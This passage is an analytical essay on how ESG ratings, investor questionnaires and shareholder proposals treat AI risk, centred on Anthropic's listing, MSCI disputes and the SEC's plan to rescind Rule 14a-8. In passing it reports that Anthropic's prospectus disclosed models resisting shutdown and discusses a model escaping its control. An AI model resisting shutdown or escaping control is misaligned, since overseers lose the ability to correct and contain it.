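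Sustainalytics has examined AI safety more directly outside its standard rating. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI on six aspects of trustworthy AI, including risk and safety. It draws on two events from 2026: a US government directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model worldwide within days of launch, and a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sustainalytics offers the comparison as a way to spot trouble "before it appears in revenue or margin", so it treats safety problems as an early sign of financial loss.

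### Grades for safety alone

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers on areas including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Zhipu ranked well below them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute still concluded that the industry needed to fundamentally rethink its approach to safety.

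Anthropic thus ranked among the best companies in the safety index, and a year later Sustainalytics rated it high risk. Both judgements can be right, because the institute compares AI developers with one another, and a developer can be more careful than its rivals but still a much riskier business than a supermarket or a maker of accounting software. An investor choosing between labs will learn more from the safety index, but needs something like Lupu's analysis to find out what Anthropic's conflicts of interest might cost.

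The institute's grades are also relative in practice, since readers look first at who came top. But readers can still see its general warning about the industry beside the ranking. MSCI's letter grade can't convey such a warning because MSCI adjusts it relative to a company's peers.

### Why raters disagree

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, while credit ratings from different agencies agree almost completely. The researchers traced 56% of the disagreement to how raters measured the same attributes, 38% to which attributes they included and 6% to how they weighted them.

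Raters of AI companies disagree about scope if one assesses model safety and another leaves it out. They disagree about measurement if both assess it but one checks whether the company has a safety policy while the other counts accidents. Since weights explain so little of the divergence, agreeing on how important AI safety is would not bring raters much closer. They would first have to agree on what to assess and how to measure it.

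Agreement or disagreement among raters does not prove a rating right or wrong. MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P all gave Nvidia good ratings, but they could all have overlooked the same thing. MSCI presents its low correlation with other raters as a strength, because it tries to measure something distinctive.

In 2026 Berg and three other researchers made a more damaging accusation against MSCI in a working paper, *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings*. They argue that, by MSCI's account, an internal committee overrides its model's rating changes. They suspect that MSCI does this to stay in line with competitors and to spare investors the cost of trading when a grade changes. Their evidence includes the bunching of companies' scores near the thresholds between letter grades.

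MSCI rejects this. It says the researchers could not fully reconstruct its scoring for 2014 to 2022, that its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores, and that the committee reviews changes only in limited, defined cases. It discloses the committee's adjustments and lets clients see the unadjusted scores. At least a quarter of its ratings change each year, and the current scores of about 9,000 companies show no systematic bunching near the thresholds.

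MSCI's point about access to competitors' scores directly addresses one of the suspected motives. The smooth distribution in 2026 is weaker evidence, because the accusation concerns earlier years and MSCI concedes that it dealt with "historical patterns" by changing its method. The turnover figure is also weak evidence, since even more ratings might have changed without the committee. Clients who can see the unadjusted scores are best placed to check who is right.

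MSCI's 2026 model also includes a published rule that limits small rating changes. A company whose score crosses a grade threshold keeps its old grade until the score is more than 0.1 points past the threshold. MSCI expects this to cut borderline rating changes by about 5%. A buffer that narrow would be unlikely to hide a serious AI accident. MSCI also planned to update grades more often than once a year.

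The EU has regulated ESG raters since 2 July 2026. According to Clarity AI's *Regulatory Disclosures*, the new rules are meant to promote transparency, good governance and independence. They may help outsiders see how a rater reached a grade, but they let each rater decide whether to include AI safety in its grades.

### How sustainable funds came to own so much Big Tech

Ellmen's point that fund managers saw few ESG obstacles in technology is part of the explanation, and low emissions are another part. According to Morningstar's *In an AI Led Stock Market Sustainable Investments Struggle to Keep Up*, indexes built on ESG factors have tended to do better when industries with low carbon emissions, such as technology and communications, lead the market.

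Index design adds to the effect. For one family of ESG indexes, MSCI (2026) aims to include half of each sector by market value and chooses companies mainly by their ESG rating and industry-adjusted score. Suppose technology makes up 30% of the market and one chip company makes up 5%. An index that holds half of every sector still has 30% of its money in technology. If it includes the chip company, that company's share roughly doubles to 10%, because the index leaves out half the market by value.

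In May 2026, Eurizon's *YourIndex SICAV*, a fund based on MSCI's World Selection index, held 11.10% of its assets in Nvidia, 6.45% in Microsoft and 4.83% in one class of Alphabet shares. These three companies made up more than a fifth of the fund, about the same share as Caldecott's seven companies made up of the ordinary MSCI World index.

This undermines the defence of relative grades, that investors can deal with an industry's danger by holding less of it. A fund that follows such an index doesn't make that choice. The peer adjustment removes a danger that all technology companies share from their grades, and the index keeps technology at roughly its normal weight, so the danger doesn't affect the size of the holding either.

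A fund that excludes one of the largest companies loses returns when a few of those companies lead the market. In 2025, sustainability indexes had their second-worst year relative to the market since Morningstar's study began in 2018. A manager who worries about AI may still hold Nvidia because clients would notice the lost returns before anything else.

### The evidence that ratings work

Defenders of ESG ratings often cite Meta. Morningstar's *Why Isn't Meta Considered Sustainable?* notes that Sustainalytics had rated the company a high risk, partly because of data privacy, before Apple changed the privacy settings on its phones. The change cost Meta an estimated $10 billion, and Meta's shares fell 64% in 2022. However, Apple's change was only one cause of the fall, and the shares later recovered.

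Ceccarelli and Wang offer much better evidence, from a large group of American companies. They tested whether ESG ratings helped investors tell which companies would handle AI badly, using the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew attention to the risks of AI as well as its promise. They took MSCI scores from before the release and measured each company's abnormal return, the part of its share price change that general market movements do not explain, from one trading day before the release to ten days after.

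The lowest-rated fifth of companies averaged an abnormal return of −2.9 percentage points, and the highest-rated fifth averaged 1.0. After adjusting for differences such as size, debt and industry, the lowest-rated fifth did 2.29 points worse than the middle fifth. The differences among better-rated companies were too small to distinguish from chance, so the ratings seem to have been most useful as a warning about the worst companies.

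Ceccarelli and Wang explain this pattern with a model in which the probability of an AI incident is p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)². The term p₀ is the risk without AI, z is how much the company uses AI, s is the quality of its risk management on a scale from 0 to 1, and η scales their combined effect. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the squared term from 0.64 to 0.36, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the term only from 0.09 to 0.01. Improving risk management therefore prevents more incidents at companies where it is poor, especially if they use a lot of AI.

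Several of their other results fit this explanation:

- The link between ratings and returns was much stronger among the 17% or so of companies most exposed to AI. In that group, the lowest-rated companies did a further 4.79 points worse.
- The link with AI exposure came from the social part of the rating, and scores for privacy and data security had the strongest association with returns.
- Options that protect against a severe fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social scores. Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts according to ESG scores, so investors seem to have reacted to the risk of a disaster more than to lower expected profits.
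- Companies with better ratings before the release suffered fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024.

The window around the release also included a Federal Reserve interest rate decision, which could have affected weaker companies more. But the result holds in shorter windows that end before the decision, and with ratings from S&P and Sustainalytics. Low-rated companies also fell behind again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid reports of disagreements over safety.

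Among companies heavily exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated and bet against the best-rated earned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. A fund that avoided the worst-rated companies therefore gave up a lot of money. Ceccarelli and Wang see this return as the reward investors demand for bearing the risk of a disaster. It could also mean that investors overreacted in 2022, or that the worst-rated companies did better than expected.

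Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies to study the use of AI separately from its development. This exclusion is the study's most important limit for frontier AI. The harms they considered were data breaches, discrimination, misinformation and lawsuits over faulty products, all of which can affect one company without affecting the rest of the market. A fund can reasonably treat a poor social score as a reason to question a bank about its AI, but the study is not a comparable reason to trust a good score for an AI lab.

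## Disclosure, shareholder votes and the US campaign against ESG

Investors who worry about AI usually start by asking companies to disclose more, and may turn to a shareholder vote if the answers are poor. US politicians and regulators are trying to limit how investors use those votes.

### Ten indicators and 42 questions

Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) is a guide for investors who want to question companies about AI. Alphinity is an Australian fund manager, and CSIRO is Australia's national science agency. They interviewed 28 listed companies, including Microsoft and Shell, and designed an assessment in three steps:

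1. The investor checks which of 27 common uses of AI a company is exposed to, and whether each is a high, medium or low risk.
2. It scores the company on ten governance indicators, worth one point each.
3. If the company is heavily exposed or scores badly, the investor works through up to 42 detailed questions, grouped under Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

*Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), a paper by members of the same team, sets out the arithmetic of the first step. One of the three inputs is an "impact level", based on how many of nine environmental and social topics a use of AI affects. Eight or more topics make the impact high, and three or fewer make it low. The count ignores how severe the harm is, so an AI tool that could kill a million people but affected only health and safety would have a low impact level, while a tool with mild effects on emissions,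 privacy, staff and five other topics would have a high one. The other two inputs, regulatory risk and whether the effects are systemic, could correct this, and investors can override the result.

Companies can earn some of the ten governance points with a document.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Is a document enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | The board or a committee is responsible for AI and receives a report at least once a year | Partly |
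| Board capability | At least one director has strong technology experience | No |
| Public policy | The company publishes a policy that follows recognised standards | Yes |
| Sensitive uses | The policy covers high-risk uses, such as facial recognition | Yes |
| Target | The policy has clear targets, such as the share of staff trained | Yes |
| Dedicated responsibility | A person or team oversees responsible AI | Partly |
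| Staff awareness | The company runs an awareness programme | No |
| Integration | The policy is part of risk management, product development and purchasing | Partly |
| Incidents | The company tracks AI incidents and reports them internally | No |
| Metrics | The company publishes figures linked to its policy | No |

A policy alone earns about three points, which Alphinity and CSIRO class as weak. However, a company that meets the first eight indicators counts as strong even if it doesn't track incidents or publish figures.

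The 42 questions are more demanding. In the guide's worked example, a consumer company has appropriate privacy and security policies but still gets a "weak" grade for them, partly because there is little evidence of regular audits.

The scoring is less convincing. Lee and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 5 by how much the company discloses, with 5 for "comprehensive and exemplary disclosure". A lab that tests its models carefully but keeps the results secret would get 0, while a lab that fully described a poor testing programme could get 5. The investor decides the final grade and can correct for this, but only by relying on their own judgement of the tests.

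The toolkit has 13 mandatory questions and 8 additional ones for companies that provide foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier labs build. The sample question in the guide closest to model safety is whether independent experts evaluate the company's models. A lab could truthfully answer yes even if the experts had found its model dangerous. Lee and colleagues also propose six mandatory metrics: energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, waste, system performance (such as accuracy and freedom from bias), model size and training time. An investor could not learn from these metrics whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or whether its operators could shut it down.

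This is partly because the team wrote for investors in every sector, and most of the companies they interviewed use AI without building frontier models. They also drew 67% of the questions from the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, so the questionnaire largely follows what regulators were asking for at the time.

Investors have published more guides since then. Abrams lists several, including one by the British pension manager Railpen that turns principles into expectations on governance, oversight and disclosure. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, goes further by treating AI as a systemic risk to long-term returns and expecting companies to govern it like other major operational risks. But as Abrams describes them, these guides still mostly concern how a company organises itself, and he mentions no test that a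 model would have to pass.

### What companies disclose now

Of the companies that Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI but only 10% published one. The true rates were probably lower, because 34% of the companies they invited refused an interview, some saying they had not done much with AI yet. Alphinity and CSIRO also repeatedly found companies that had a framework but showed little evidence of using it. ISS later found that about 8% of more than 3,000 US-listed companies disclose board oversight of AI, so most don't disclose even this basic information. The ISS figure doesn't show that disclosure has got worse, because it measures something different.

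Large AI developers publish more about their models but leave gaps elsewhere. Anthropic publishes none of the environmental figures that Caldecott and Thomä looked for. The closest available figure is in a proposed air permit for a gas-powered campus in West Virginia, reportedly meant for Anthropic. The permit would allow emissions of up to about 11 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year. This is a legal limit for one site and may be well above the site's actual emissions. The figure is public only because the project needed a permit.

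Defenders of disclosure call it a first step. Alphinity and CSIRO expected few companies to meet all their requirements at first, and hoped companies would disclose more as more investors asked. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's listing. He told the Associated Press that a public company faces many more questions, and answers them partly because the law requires it and partly to win investors' trust (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

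Anthropic's prospectus supports Gadinis's argument more than it supports voluntary questionnaires. Securities law required the company to describe its risks, and it told investors about models resisting shutdown, which none of the guide's sample questions covers. Investors who want to know about loss of control may therefore learn more by asking regulators to require disclosure than by sending companies questionnaires, though either kind of disclosure only helps if somebody can act on it.

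### How a proposal gets to a vote

Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can file a proposal of up to 500 words after holding $25,000 of a company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The company may leave it out on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business or would micromanage the company. Otherwise the company prints it, usually with the board's advice to vote against it, and shareholders vote at the annual meeting.

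The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, filed a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI in the business and disclose any ethical guidelines. Apple argued that this was ordinary business and asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to agree that it could leave the proposal off the ballot. The staff refused, and the proposal won 37.5% of the vote in 2024. A similar AFL-CIO proposal at Netflix that June won about 43%.

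Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that often files shareholder proposals on social issues, asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. The proposals included risks to public welfare, which go beyond single materiality. They won about 21% of votes at Microsoft in December 2023 and less than 20% at Alphabet and Meta in 2024.

None of the shareholders who filed these proposals asked how a company would prevent a catastrophe or keep control of its models. The rule encourages modest requests, because a proposal for a report has a good chance of reaching the ballot, while a proposal that a lab stop training above a certain level of capability invites the objection that it micromanages the company. Shareholders might avoid that objection by asking for a report on how the company would shut down a model that escaped its control.

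### When founders control the vote

The votes at Alphabet and Meta are low partly because the founders of both companies hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg alone controls about 60% of the votes at Meta. If insiders hold 60% and oppose a proposal, it can win at most 40%. A result of 18% would then mean that 45% of the outside votes were in favour.

Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. If shareholders have voted on a subject three times in five years and the latest proposal won less than 25% of the vote, the company can temporarily exclude new proposals on it.

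| Votes held by insiders who oppose | Highest possible result | Outside support needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 62.5% |

These figures assume that every shareholder votes. Many small investors don't, so the founders' share of the votes cast is even larger.

A defeated proposal can still embarrass a board, especially if most outside shareholders supported it. But a founder with a secure majority of the votes can't lose his seat over it, so the company can wait for the embarrassment to pass.

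### What investors asked before Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the shareholder votes, and some investors objected to the company before it listed. SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*), had already warned investors that SpaceX's governance weakened their ability to hold management to account. It asked Anthropic to delay its listing over safety concerns (Investing.com, *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). It also urged Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks handling the sale, to postpone it, and on 10 November it wrote to prospective investors urging caution.

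*Anthropic IPO Raises Concerns Around Extreme AI Risks*, research by the charity Oxfam America, identified six major risks and criticised the company's oversight.

Writing to the banks was a sensible tactic, because people who do not yet own shares have no vote and a company cannot easily list without underwriters. But underwriters earn their fees by completing the sale. The warnings evidently did not deter enough buyers to affect it. Anthropic listed nine days after SOC's letter to investors and raised $26 billion in a private placement on top of its record share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

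Those buyers have little say in how Anthropic is run, because they can't elect any director whom the founders oppose. Ortutay describes a board of seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees get no financial stake in the company from the trust's share, elects three of them. Ordinary shareholders elect another three, so the founders' majority decides those seats. The trust nominates the seventh, who may break ties, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the choice.

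The trust is supposed to protect the company's mission, but Gadinis points out that it does not control the directors' daily decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them. Under this structure, safety depends heavily on the founders. It could help them resist shareholders who want models released faster, but also those who want more caution. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly, for instance if Chinese competitors offer models with fewer guardrails.

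In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reported that researchers at Harvard Law School had the opposite worry, that investors could block Anthropic's safety mission. Outside investors cannot do that alone in an ordinary vote as long as the founders keep their majority, but the risk would grow if the founders sold their shares or came to agree with Wall Street.

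Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation do have one unusual right under Delaware law, which is to sue over whether its directors have balanced profit against the public interest. To sue, they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which is well within reach of a pension fund. Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A board that kept careful records of its reasons would probably be safe, even if its decision turned out badly.

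### The argument from fiduciary duty

The Republican campaign against ESG starts from fiduciary duty, a principle that most responsible investors accept. A retired teacher in Florida can't easily move a state pension elsewhere. If the manager votes the pension's shares for emissions cuts that reduce returns, the teacher pays for a political cause they may oppose. The objection is strongest against the largest index managers, who vote on behalf of millions of people without asking them.

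A 2023 Florida law requires managers of public money to base decisions on "pecuniary" factors, meaning those they expect to have a material effect on risk or return, and bars them from giving up returns to advance social, political or ideological interests. This comes close to making single materiality a legal requirement. A Florida fund could still ask an AI lab how it contains its models, because an accident could wipe out the value of the fund's shares, but it could not cite the potential deaths as its reason for asking.

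The campaign has had mixed results in court:

- Missouri required financial advisers to get a client's signed consent before they considered social or other non-financial goals. A federal judge struck down the rules in August 2024.
- In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to members of its pension plan by letting BlackRock's ESG aims influence the plan. The dispute was largely about how BlackRock voted its shares. The judge later awarded no damages because the members had not proved a loss.
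- Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal output. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

The coal case matters most for AI. The obvious way for a universal owner to slow a dangerous race between AI labs is to press all the labs at once, and a hostile state could describe that as using stakes in rival companies to restrict what they produce. Asking each lab separately about its safety tests carries much less legal risk but does less to slow the race. Cautious managers therefore have a reason to choose the weaker approach even before any final judgment.

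### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. In a speech in October 2025, its chairman, Paul Atkins, had said that activists had politicised annual meetings and that shareholder proposals took up companies' time and money. He also questioned whether Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, gives shareholders any right to vote on non-binding requests. If it doesn't, the federal rule forces companies to hold votes that state law does not provide for.

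The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of investors that has filed proposals for more than fifty years, called the plan an attack on shareholders' fundamental rights. ICCR (2026) argues that proposals open a dialogue with companies, which has produced governance policies that many industries now regard as best practice. That is plausible, though companies might have adopted some of those policies anyway. It is a reason to think the rule is useful, but it doesn't answer Atkins's point about Delaware law.

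The SEC has to consider public comments and vote again before it can rescind the rule. But it had already weakened the process in November 2025, when its staff announced that they would stop ruling on most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the coming season. Staff would no longer issue the kind of refusal that put the AFL-CIO's request on Apple's ballot, and a shareholder whose proposal was left out might have to go to court.

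The number of shareholder proposals fell to a new low in 2026, while average support rose to 27.9%. The average may have risen only because weaker proposals disappeared. If five proposals win 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 45%, their average is 25%. Without the two least popular, the average is 35%, even if no shareholder changes their mind. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors have become more supportive of such requests, although it does suggest that the remaining proposals have a serious following.

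When filing becomes harder, proposals on new subjects are affected most. Proposals on loss of control would probably start with low support, as many climate proposals once did, and filers would need several years to build it. Shareholders may never be able to file one at Anthropic, because someone who bought $25,000 of shares at the listing could not file until November 2027, probably for the 2028 meeting, and the federal rule on shareholder proposals may be gone by then. State law could then set a much higher bar. Since 2025, Texas has let some listed companies require a filer to hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting stock.

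Conservatives would also lose the rule, which some of them have used to press companies on AI. In 2024 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that regularly opposes ESG, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI. The proposal received about 36% of the votes, more than Arjuna's misinformation proposal at the same meeting. Apple shareholders rejected a similar request from the group in 2025. The group was concerned about privacy and the use of other people's work and, like the AFL-CIO, did not ask about catastrophe. But its Microsoft proposal won almost as much support as the unions' proposal at Apple, which suggests that a request for AI oversight can attract investors who would never vote for one labelled ESG.
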